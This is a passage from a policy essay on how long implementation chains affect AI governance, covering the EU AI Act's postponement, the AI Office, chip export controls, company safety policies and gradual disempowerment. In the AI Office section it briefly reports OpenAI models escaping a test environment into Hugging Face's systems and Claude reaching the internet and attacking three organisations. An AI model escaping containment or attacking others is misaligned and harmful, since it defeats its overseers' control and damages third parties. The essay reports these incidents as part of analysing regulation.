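*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also objects to plans that treat political will as fixed. It proposes talking to the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how much political will there is. That would be an attempt to change the climate that all the later links share. In the 0.9 row of the table, with one attempt at each link, raising the chance of a favourable climate from 80 to 90 percent would raise the chain's chance of success from 0.41 to 0.46. Making one of the thirteen actors certain to agree would raise it only to 0.44.

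The case for more advocates is strong for remedies such as compulsory audits, which somebody could draft fairly quickly. It is much weaker for gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a plan for the problem, and more campaigners for a tax on AI revenue, for example, would still need somebody to define AI revenue.

### Test results that nobody has to act on

Towards the other end of the chain, governments have developed their ability to test AI much faster than their power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills as they stood on 30 July 2026. None of the twenty jurisdictions, which included the UK, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU, has a developer of the most advanced models. Eleven had a body for evaluating AI, but only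 the EU's could act on what it found.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on evaluation, 136 in all. Only six of these provisions were in binding law, and only two of the six placed a duty on the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required self-assessment. Most provisions also did not define what result would count as a failure. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change a model.

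Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. The omission matters little if the authority did the assessment itself, but much more if a company did. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

A body without legal powers can still have influence. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Companies may also fix a fault because it is embarrassing or bad for business. The study could not measure how often companies respond to such pressure, since it recorded what the documents require and left out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

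Voluntary fixes seem least likely for structural risks. A company has its own reasons to act if it learns that its model can help people make weapons, but little reason to act if it learns that customers are using the model to replace their staff, because the product is then working as intended. Structural risks also get little attention in official assessments. Only five provisions on risk assessment mention concentration of power, compared with 21 that mention cyber risks.

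This gap may be easier to close than many others in the chain, because each government can act alone. Schwab and colleagues point out that the testing bodies already exist and mostly lack a mandate, and argue that governments can close gaps like this without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to ban.

### When everyone complies and the risk remains

Even if every link holds, a policy can still suffer a theory failure, because the remedy may rest on a mistaken idea of what causes the problem. Suppose the tax on AI revenue passes, companies pay it, and the money reaches the public. Kulveit and colleagues themselves explain that if a government lives on AI revenue and also pays its citizens an income, the citizens depend on the government much more than it depends on them. The tax would then protect people's living standards at the expense of their political power.

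This outcome is not certain. Norway has drawn much of its public revenue from oil for decades and is still a democracy. But it is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its people still work and pay tax.

The subsidies for human participation could also fail if employers claimed them for people whose advice nobody follows. Employment and labour's share of GDP would hold up while AI systems made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track who makes major corporate decisions as well as labour's share of GDP. In this example, labour's share alone would not reveal the problem.

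A remedy can also work in one country and fail globally. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. This could happen even if every official in the cautious countries did their job well.

A policy's overall chance of success is the chance that it goes through as planned multiplied by the chance that the theory behind it is right. If the tax has a 0.48 chance of going through as planned, and then a 0.5 chance of reducing the risk, its overall chance of success is 0.24. Persistence and packaging raise only the first probability, and if the remedy does harm, they make that harm more likely.

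To tell a failed theory from poor implementation, evaluators need to know both whether conduct changed and whether the risk fell. If employers never took the subsidies, the theory remains untested. While researchers still disagree about how to define gradual disempowerment, it is very hard to tell whether that risk has fallen.

The theory of the risk may itself be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. The paper says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it. People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently used strikes and collective bargaining to demand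 rules on AI.

Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. So although resistance is likely, it may not restore anyone's influence, especially if countries that accept AI outcompete those that resist it. The critique is more convincing as an argument against expecting every country to follow the same path. The EU's employment protections may soften the effect of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can exert tighter control than most governments over how companies use AI.

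If Jedlička is right, some ways of reducing the risk bypass the thirteen activities. A union can negotiate limits on AI directly with an employer, without a new law or technical standard. Protests might also improve the conditions for legislation, although a violent conflict could just as easily produce a rushed law or a crackdown. The effect of a tax or subsidy might then also depend on the country. A subsidy for keeping people in work would probably change little where employers already find it hard to dismiss workers, but could matter a great deal where dismissal is easier.

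## Two chains inside one law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains a long policy chain and a short one that can be compared. The long chain consists of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which depend on technical standards, national authorities, independent assessors and thousands of firms. The rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, depend on a few developers and one regulator. By December 2026, that regulator was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents, while the EU had postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

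### How a high-risk rule reaches a company

Some high-risk systems are standalone tools used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending or policing. Others are parts of products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws. In both cases, several groups must act before a company changes its conduct.

| Link | Who acts | Original deadline | What happened |
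|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | April 2025 | One standard appeared in October 2026 |
| National authorities | 27 governments | 2 August 2025 | Nine countries had named both required kinds by June 2026 |
| Independent assessment | Bodies that the national authorities approve | In time for the duties | Approval has to wait for the authorities |
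| Compliance, stand-alone systems | Firms | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance, systems in products | Firms | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and standards turn them into procedures that engineers can follow. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. Their first standard, on quality management, came out 41 months after the request, and the others are still in development.

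A company can comply with the law without a standard if it works out the requirements itself and accepts the risk that a regulator will disagree. The standards were therefore never a clearance in the strict sense, but legislators came to treat them as one. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists late standards, late guidance and late national authorities as the legislators' reasons for the postponement.

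The Commission had to write some of the guidance. It now has until 1 August 2027 to explain how makers of products such as lifts should combine the Act with existing safety law, which leaves those makers a year before their duties apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports a complaint from Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel that the Commission takes too long to write guidelines and that the process favours established companies.

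### Counting the missing authorities

Each country had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale and can fine companies, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent assessors. The closest thing to an official count is the Commission's list of national contact points. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that eight of the 27 countries were on it in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. That count may be too high, because the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

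The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked at national laws and announcements instead. It found that by 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or had plans to, and six had named neither. Austria was one of the six, and on 30 July an Austrian opposition party said the country still had no authority.

These sources disagree about individual countries. The institute counts Denmark as finished because a Danish law named three authorities in August 2025, but Denmark's entry on the Commission's list is blank. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., says the country still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that every country complied, but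 the firm apparently counted existing product inspectors whose work might come to involve AI, including Greece's recycling agency.

Naming an authority can itself require a chain of steps. Germany's cabinet adopted a bill on 10 February 2026 to give both jobs to the federal network regulator, but in June the bill still had to pass two chambers of parliament. Cyprus took a quicker route by giving all the roles to its communications commissioner. All 27 governments have met a separate requirement to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, probably because most of those bodies already existed and had their powers.

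If each of the 27 governments had had an independent 90 percent chance of naming its authorities on time, about 24 would have done so. Only nine were ready more than ten months after the deadline, which is hard to explain as a series of unrelated delays. Some governments may have given the task little priority from the start. Talk of a postponement, which had begun by the autumn of 2025, may also have given all of them the same reason to wait.

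The delay holds up some firms more than others. Most providers of stand-alone systems can assess their own products. Certain biometric systems need independent assessment, as do products that already needed it under older safety laws. A manufacturer whose own country has no authority can still use an approved body in another member state. But assessment bodies need staff who understand AI, and they cannot begin this work until some country has an authority to approve them.

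### Eight months to change the dates

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill amending the Act. The duties would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available. Companies with stand-alone systems would then have six months to comply, and makers of products with AI inside would have twelve. If the tools never came, the duties would still start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for products.

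The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament made those final dates the only start dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that both rejected making the start depend on a later decision by the Commission. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presents as a step towards a more competitive Europe. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

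The EU therefore agreed to a postponement in a little over eight months, whereas its standards bodies had spent more than three years on the first standard. Only three institutions had to settle the text, and few of their members objected. Parliament's two lead committees backed it by 101 votes to nine. Missing the deadline would also have had an immediate effect, because thousands of companies would have become legally bound by duties that few regulators were ready to enforce. The standards bodies and national governments seem to have faced few consequences for their own delays.

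If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling at its recent rate, it will drop about thirtyfold during the sixteen-month delay for stand-alone systems.

The postponement also weakens the rules. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the duties apply can stay on sale without meeting them, provided its design does not change significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A supplier could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but it still gives suppliers a reason not to update old designs.

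### A failed link or sensible sequencing

Consumer and digital rights groups tend to see the postponement as a reward for failure. In a 2025 letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations complained that "almost no Member State has fulfilled these critical obligations". They asked the Commission to make governments act by using its powers, which include infringement proceedings (legal cases against member states). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

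Their case is partly about procedure. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. Yet it estimated that the new timetable alone would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, which suggests that the amendments were more than technical.

Others regard the delay as sensible sequencing. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that its members need standards and practical guidance before the rules apply. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes employers and trade unions, supported matching the dates to the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the longer timetable reasonable. On this view, without standards, careful companies would have had to spend money on compliance measures based on guesswork, and each country's regulator might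 have judged those measures differently.

Raposo (2026) is dissatisfied for a different reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the omnibus only gave Brussels more time and left the excessive demands in place. If that is right, the duties will be just as hard to meet in December 2027.

The sequencing argument is convincing for standards, because companies need them while they are still designing a product and good ones take time to write. It is much weaker for authorities, because a government can choose an agency without a technical standard, and nine governments had already done so. Better sequencing would have postponed the duties that needed standards while still pressing the remaining governments to name their authorities.

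The fixed dates also make the sequencing less secure. Under the Commission's version, the date when the rules apply could have depended on when the standards arrived. Now the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready, and in October 2026, with 14 months left, one standard had been published. If most of the others appear during 2027, supporters of sequencing will have a good case. A second postponement would suggest that the extra time had mainly removed the pressure to finish.

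### One regulator and a few developers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must meet transparency requirements, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only enforcer, and it doesn't need national governments to appoint authorities before it can act.

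The Commission had not yet requested standards for these models by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice instead. Developers can rely on the code to show how they meet their duties, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The EU accepted less legal certainty to have this link in the chain ready on time.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after a one-year wait. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

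Two incidents tested the AI Office early. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 9 October, about ten weeks after the powers began, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone out. One topic was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

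On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month. But the decision might slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

A formal investigation would also be several steps away from a penalty. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law allows this. The Commission would have to open a case, show that the Act covers such tests, establish a breach and defend any fine in court. If it had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each step, it would have a 41 percent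 chance of imposing a fine that stands. A company might change its conduct before then, because an investigation is embarrassing and expensive.

### Other explanations for the difference

On this evidence, the shorter chain has done better. It stayed on schedule and produced enforcement action within months. But the two sets of rules differ in more than the number of links, and one law is not enough to show how much each difference mattered.

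One difference is the number of companies. A few dozen officials can write to every leading developer, but not to every employer with a hiring system. The number also affects politics, because thousands of firms across 27 countries can complain about the cost of compliance to their own governments, which vote in the Council.

Industry groups pushed for the postponement. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the delay necessary. Two telecoms associations wanted the high-risk duties to begin a full year after the standards were in place. But Google and Meta also develop general-purpose models, and the omnibus did not change the dates for those models. It also strengthened the AI Office's power over AI systems that developers build on their own models. Lobbying by big technology companies therefore cannot fully explain the postponement,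 unless they cared much more about the high-risk rules than about the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU's competitiveness agenda is a stronger rival explanation to chain length. In November 2024, five months before the standards bodies missed their first deadline, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Their call followed a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on Europe's weak economic performance. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and AI. The EU might well have made some cut in the high-risk rules even if every standard had been ready. The agenda would also help to explain why the rules for AI models were not cut, since most of the leading developers are American and lighter rules for them would do less for European firms.

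But the agenda does not explain why the standards were late, and the postponement would have been much harder to defend if they had been on time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that attributed slow implementation to fears about competitiveness, and weak enforcement to shortages of staff and money. Most likely, the long chain gave politicians who already wanted lighter rules a respectable reason to delay them, because it produced more missed deadlines than a short chain would have.

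The omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December. It did not have to wait for a harmonised standard, and it was popular, which may have mattered just as much. But many steps can remain after a rule's start date. Enforcement still falls largely to national authorities, so in a country without one the ban could be in force for some time before anybody checks compliance.

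The faster chain has not yet made AI safer either, at least in any way that anyone has measured. The duty to assess and reduce risks had applied for eleven months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. There might have been more such incidents without the Act, but two cases are too few to tell. The regulator had so far only sent letters, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

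The two sets of rules also deal with different kinds of harm. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, there is a victim, a date and a developer to question. The high-risk rules come closer to structural AI risk because they require human oversight in areas such as hiring and lending. This requirement resembles the limits on AI that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Those limits would have to cover every employer that hands important decisions to AI, so they would probably need something like the high-risk chain, with its many firms and national authorities.

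## Removing steps and actors from the chain

Removing a link that succeeds with probability p multiplies the whole chain's chance of success by 1/p, as long as the other links' chances don't change. Removing a link that succeeds 95 percent of the time makes the chain about 5 percent more likely to succeed, while removing one that succeeds half the time makes it twice as likely.

Reformers who only count links can easily remove the wrong ones. Suppose a programme needs the agreement of four actors, whose chances of agreeing are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50.

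| Change | Chance that the programme succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Remove the 0.95 link | 0.36 |
| Remove the 0.95 and 0.90 links | 0.40 |
| Raise the 0.50 link to 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Remove the 0.50 link | 0.68 |

Making the most reluctant actor slightly more willing improves the chain's chance of success as much as removing the two most willing actors. In general, raising a link's chance of success from p to p + d multiplies the chain's chance by 1 + d/p, so the same increase helps most at the weakest link. It may also be hardest to achieve there, because an actor who refuses half the time usually has a reason.

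Removing one link can weaken another. Suppose a ministry's lawyers approve 90 percent of new rules, and 90 percent of those survive in court. A new rule then has an 81 percent chance of passing both steps. If supporters skip the legal review and only 75 percent of unreviewed rules survive in court, the shorter chain is less likely to succeed.

A new agency can take over several later steps, but somebody has to create it first. Suppose a programme needs ten clearances, each with a 0.9 chance of approval, which gives it a 0.35 chance overall. A new agency that replaced six of them with one decision would leave five clearances and a 0.59 chance. But the agency needs a law, a budget and a director, and if each has a 0.8 chance, the programme's overall chance drops to 0.30. The reform is worth trying if supporters can return to the old route when it fails, which raises the chance to 0.47, though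 they will have lost time. Once the agency is open, every later programme starts with the 0.59 chance.

### Simpler programmes and direct payment

Pressman and Wildavsky advised governments to keep programmes simple and use the most direct means available. They thought the economic theory behind the Oakland programme was mistaken and devoted a chapter to it. EDA wanted jobs but paid for buildings, which could produce those jobs only if the airline expanded and the unemployed learned new skills.

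They preferred to subsidise wages. A government would pay part of the wages of each unemployed person an employer hired, and only after the hiring. Nobody would need to approve a landfill or an architect's contract, and if employers hired no one, the government would keep its money. Another argument for wage subsidies is that cheaper buildings and machinery encourage a company to use more of them, sometimes in place of workers, whereas cheaper labour encourages it to hire.

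EDA's wider spending shows how indirect its methods were. Miernyk sorted the $861 million the agency had paid out for public works by the end of 1972. Only 7 percent went to projects tied to a particular business activity, such as a new plant that needed a water supply. Another 14 percent removed some barrier to growth without a specific firm in mind. The other 79 percent paid for amenities, including many water and sewer systems. Many towns needed the sewers, but they were a roundabout way to create jobs. Miernyk admitted that the sorting was partly a matter of judgement, but thought any bias overstated the links to business.

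Wage subsidies don't teach workers skills such as aircraft repair, and employers may claim them for people they would have hired anyway. If a government subsidizes 100 hires and 60 would have happened without the subsidy, each of the 40 extra jobs costs two and a half times the subsidy for one hire.

Direct payment also works only if someone can count the result. A government could pay companies to keep people on the payroll while AI takes over their tasks, and inspectors could check the payroll. Paying companies to keep people in control of decisions is much harder. If the government paid for each decision that a person reviewed, companies would probably have people review many decisions very quickly.

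Later writers turned the preference for simplicity into general advice. *Implementing Public Policy* (Hill and Hupe, 2025) summarises a list of conditions for "perfect implementation" by two British scholars, Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn. Among other things, policymakers should make sure that there are few if any links between cause and effect, and that a single agency can do the work without depending on others. Hogwood and Gunn considered perfect implementation unattainable, so the list is more useful for comparing two designs than for judging whether one is good enough.

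### Starting from the conduct to be changed

*Backward mapping* (Elmore, 1979) proposes a way for a government to find out which links in a chain it needs. Planners usually start with what legislators intend and work down through agencies to the public. Elmore's planner starts at the other end, with the specific conduct that makes a policy necessary, and asks who is closest to that conduct and what they would need in order to change it. The planner then moves up one level at a time, asking what each organisation could contribute and leaving out any that could contribute nothing.

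Suppose a bank's loan officers accept whatever an AI system recommends, and this is the conduct to be changed. The people closest to it are the officers and the manager who sets their workload. An officer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the most useful change may be to assign fewer cases. The bank's directors could pay for more staff. The legislature might need to do only one thing, such as making the bank liable for refusals it cannot justify, and the map would not include a national AI strategy.

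The political scientist Michael Lipsky found that "street-level bureaucrats", front-line staff such as teachers and police officers, coped with too many cases by relying on routines and stereotypes. As Hill and Hupe explain, he thought that tighter control from above made this worse. A new form for each AI-assisted loan, for example, could leave loan officers with even less time to think about the applicant.

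But the person closest to the conduct often does not cause it. The bank may have set a heavy workload because its competitors did, and if it alone hires more officers, it may lose customers to cheaper banks. Backward mapping can trace the problem to the manager, but the planner must still ask what prevents the manager from acting differently. With structural AI risk, the answer will often be competition between companies or states.

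### The fixer

When a government cannot remove links, someone powerful may be able to repair them. Eugene Bardach, a scholar of public policy, called this person a "fixer" in *The Implementation Game* (1977). His model was Frank Lanterman, a California politician who spent the last part of his career on mental health reform. Lanterman stayed involved day to day after the reform became law. According to Hill and Hupe, he removed practical obstacles, influenced appointments and promoted further legislation where the first law fell short.

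A fixer can get some refusals reversed, though the number of clearances stays the same. Suppose a programme needs ten clearances and each has a 0.8 chance of being granted, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.11. A fixer who can reverse half of all refusals raises the chance for each clearance to 0.9 and the overall chance to 0.35. If the fixer leaves after the fifth clearance, the overall chance is 0.19. Oakland lost its fixers, Foley and Bradford, within months of the grant, when most of the clearances were still to come.

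The textbook chapter *Who Implements Policy?* adds that fixers need to foresee problems and build coalitions, starting with the most receptive agencies to help win over the least receptive. Few people have the power, patience and knowledge to do this across several agencies, let alone several countries. Bardach's word can also refer to someone who rigs a game, and a fixer who can get round obstructive officials may also get round conscientious ones.

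### Chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips are probably the best-known attempt to influence AI through a few suppliers. American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China, but they can regulate the companies that sell chips to it. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It did not need a new act of Congress to do this, and the main supplier is Nvidia.

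The chain is short only up to the first sale, after which chips pass through server manufacturers, cloud companies, brokers and foreign customs offices. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power. The paper also suggests that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of about 159,000 H100s to 480,000.

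The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of it. It checked the result against a separate estimate based on dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, and the two broadly agreed. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* says the controls ensured that sensitive goods did not reach "parties of concern", which is hard to reconcile with even the low end of Epoch AI's range.

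Two alleged schemes make up nearly 90 percent of the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. The first involves servers made by Super Micro. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that authorities arrested a Super Micro co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme that used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Neither allegation had been proved when Epoch AI made its estimate. If both are true, better checks on a few very large buyers would stop more smuggling than pursuing small dealers, although small deals are easier to miss.

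Some traffic is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips inside larger contracts. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026) describes a ring that used straw buyers and removed the manufacturer's labels. C4ADS recommends coordination with governments in the region, checks on who uses the chips after a sale, and continued vigilance by companies, all of which would lengthen the chain again.

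Despite these large and growing leaks, the evidence supports calling the controls a partial success, at least up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would bring China's total to roughly a tenth. China might have bought far more if American companies had been free to sell to it, but nobody can observe how much more. Chinese customers can also generally rent computing power in other countries legally.

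The main proposal for tightening chip export controls is location verification, which would help regulators establish where a chip is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines the methods, their costs and their value for enforcement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. By November the bill was one of three chip-security measures that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Adding it would be a form of packaging, since Congress nearly always passes the defence bill.

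Nvidia moved faster once its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to face Congress. Huang had dismissed reports of chip smuggling as "tall tales", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That same week, Nvidia extended its own sales restrictions and tracking (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). By then the bill had been in Congress for eighteen months.

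A department that can impose a control on its own can also abandon it. In 2025 the Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the previous administration had issued that January to limit chip exports worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) points out that BIS had stopped enforcing the rule without formally repealing it. Older restrictions on China stayed in place.

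Loosening a control can take time too. President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but a Commerce Department official told Congress two months later that the company had not sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Sales require willing buyers and sellers as well as official permission.

### Company safety policies

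A company's own safety policy can have an even shorter chain. The company's executives and board can adopt one in a few weeks, without waiting for other companies to agree or a legislature to vote. The people who write it also know the company's models better than any regulator does.

The executives and board who adopt a company's safety commitment can usually undo it. Anthropic had committed to pausing its work if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and no regulator had to approve the change. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers of an open letter criticising the company cited the decision nine months later, when it was long settled.

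How much this matters depends on how long the protection has to last. Suppose a company policy has a 0.9 chance of being adopted and then a 0.8 chance of surviving each year. A law has only a 0.3 chance of being adopted but a 0.97 chance of surviving each year. After five years, the company policy has a 0.29 chance of being in force and the law has a 0.26 chance. After ten years, the chances are 0.10 and 0.22. A company policy is therefore the better choice for a short emergency, while a law is better for a problem that develops over decades, as gradual disempowerment might.

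Companies could make their safety policies easier to adopt than to abandon. A board might give an independent body a veto over any change that weakens the policy, or the company might promise in customer contracts to keep certain safeguards. Either step adds a clearance only when the company wants to weaken its safeguards. Executives will be reluctant to accept such limits if they expect competitors not to.

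Competition is a bigger problem for structural risk than for accidents. A company that refused to let customers replace staff with its models would lose that business to a competitor, and the staff would probably lose their jobs anyway.

### Greenblatt's targeted proposals

In a 2025 blog post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked for remedies that achieve more for their difficulty, and recommended three. He called them quick guesses after about an hour and a half of work, and did not think gradual disempowerment was the most important risk from AI.

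The first is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to give outsiders enough access to retrain their models, not just write instructions for them. Other firms could then compete to offer versions that served users more faithfully. Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where some governments have separated the network from the services that run on it. Either inspectors would check the access each company provided, or the companies would hand their models to secure third parties. The scheme would still need safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons.

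The second is to give each person an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. It might warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that an election would no longer change anything. The third is to improve public awareness through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent releases of new models. Greenblatt did not count the steps each would need, but a rough count is possible.

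| Proposal | Links it needs |
|---|---|
| Mandatory interoperability | A law; technical rules for access; safeguards against misuse; compliance by developers; inspection; firms that adapt the models; users who choose the adapted versions |
| AI representatives | A developer that builds them; a reliable way to align each one with its user; money for people who cannot pay; wide use; protection from interference |
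| Public awareness | Disclosure and release by companies; convincing demonstrations; public attention |

If each link had a 0.9 chance of holding, the three chains would have a 0.48, 0.59 and 0.73 chance of succeeding. But some links are much harder than others. Mandatory interoperability has the most links, but several are easier than they look. Only a few developers have to comply, and Greenblatt thinks they could make about as much profit as before, which might soften their opposition. Also, not every firm that could adapt a model needs to do so. If ten firms each have a 0.3 chance of producing a good version, there is a 0.97 chance that at least one will, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

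He also suggests that a norm might replace the law. That would remove the legislature and perhaps the technical rules, leaving five links and a 0.59 chance of success. But developers could abandon a norm as easily as a safety policy. One commenter on the post questioned the theory behind the proposal. AI companies get their power from their profits and from having more advanced models than the public can use, and access for retraining does not obviously change either. More frequent releases would reduce the second advantage. Competition from adapted models might reduce the profits, but only if developers could not charge high prices for access.

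AI representatives need few official clearances, but the technical step is hard, and getting the timing right may be harder. Another commenter argued that until the representatives are very good, corporations and governments will use AI more skilfully than ordinary people can. By the time skill no longer matters, people may already have lost their influence. Governments might also require every representative to put the law first, and then change the law. A third commenter replied that the powerful are not one group and would often compete. That makes total capture less likely, but a citizen with a modest AI could still face a ministry with thousands of better ones.

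Raising public awareness looks the easiest because it can be done before anyone changes their conduct. An alarmed public would still have to demand something specific, and most of the thirteen activities between research and results would remain after that. Awareness mainly helps by making later actors more willing to agree.

Greenblatt gave lower priority to some popular ideas. He thought redistributing wealth was good but less productive to work on now, and that forcing companies to publish their most capable models would be both difficult and dangerous. He also doubted the value of making people who work with AI more productive, since companies already have huge incentives to do that. These priorities favour remedies that a few developers could carry out, though a developer's cooperation is the link outsiders find hardest to secure.

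### What clearances are for

Many clearances exist for good reasons, but someone who considers only the programme's chance of going ahead will treat them all as obstacles. The consultant who stopped work on Oakland's landfill may have prevented a terminal from being built on rubble. A court that reviews a new rule may protect someone the legislature overlooked. A vote lets the people who must live with a policy refuse it, and gives those who lose a reason to accept the result.

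The same calculation can include the benefit of catching errors as well as the loss from refusals. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful, and each check stops 60 percent of the harmful proposals that reach it but also 10 percent of the good ones. A good policy that goes through counts as 1 and a harmful one as −5.

| Number of checks | Share of good proposals that pass | Share of harmful proposals that pass | Average value per proposal |
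|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
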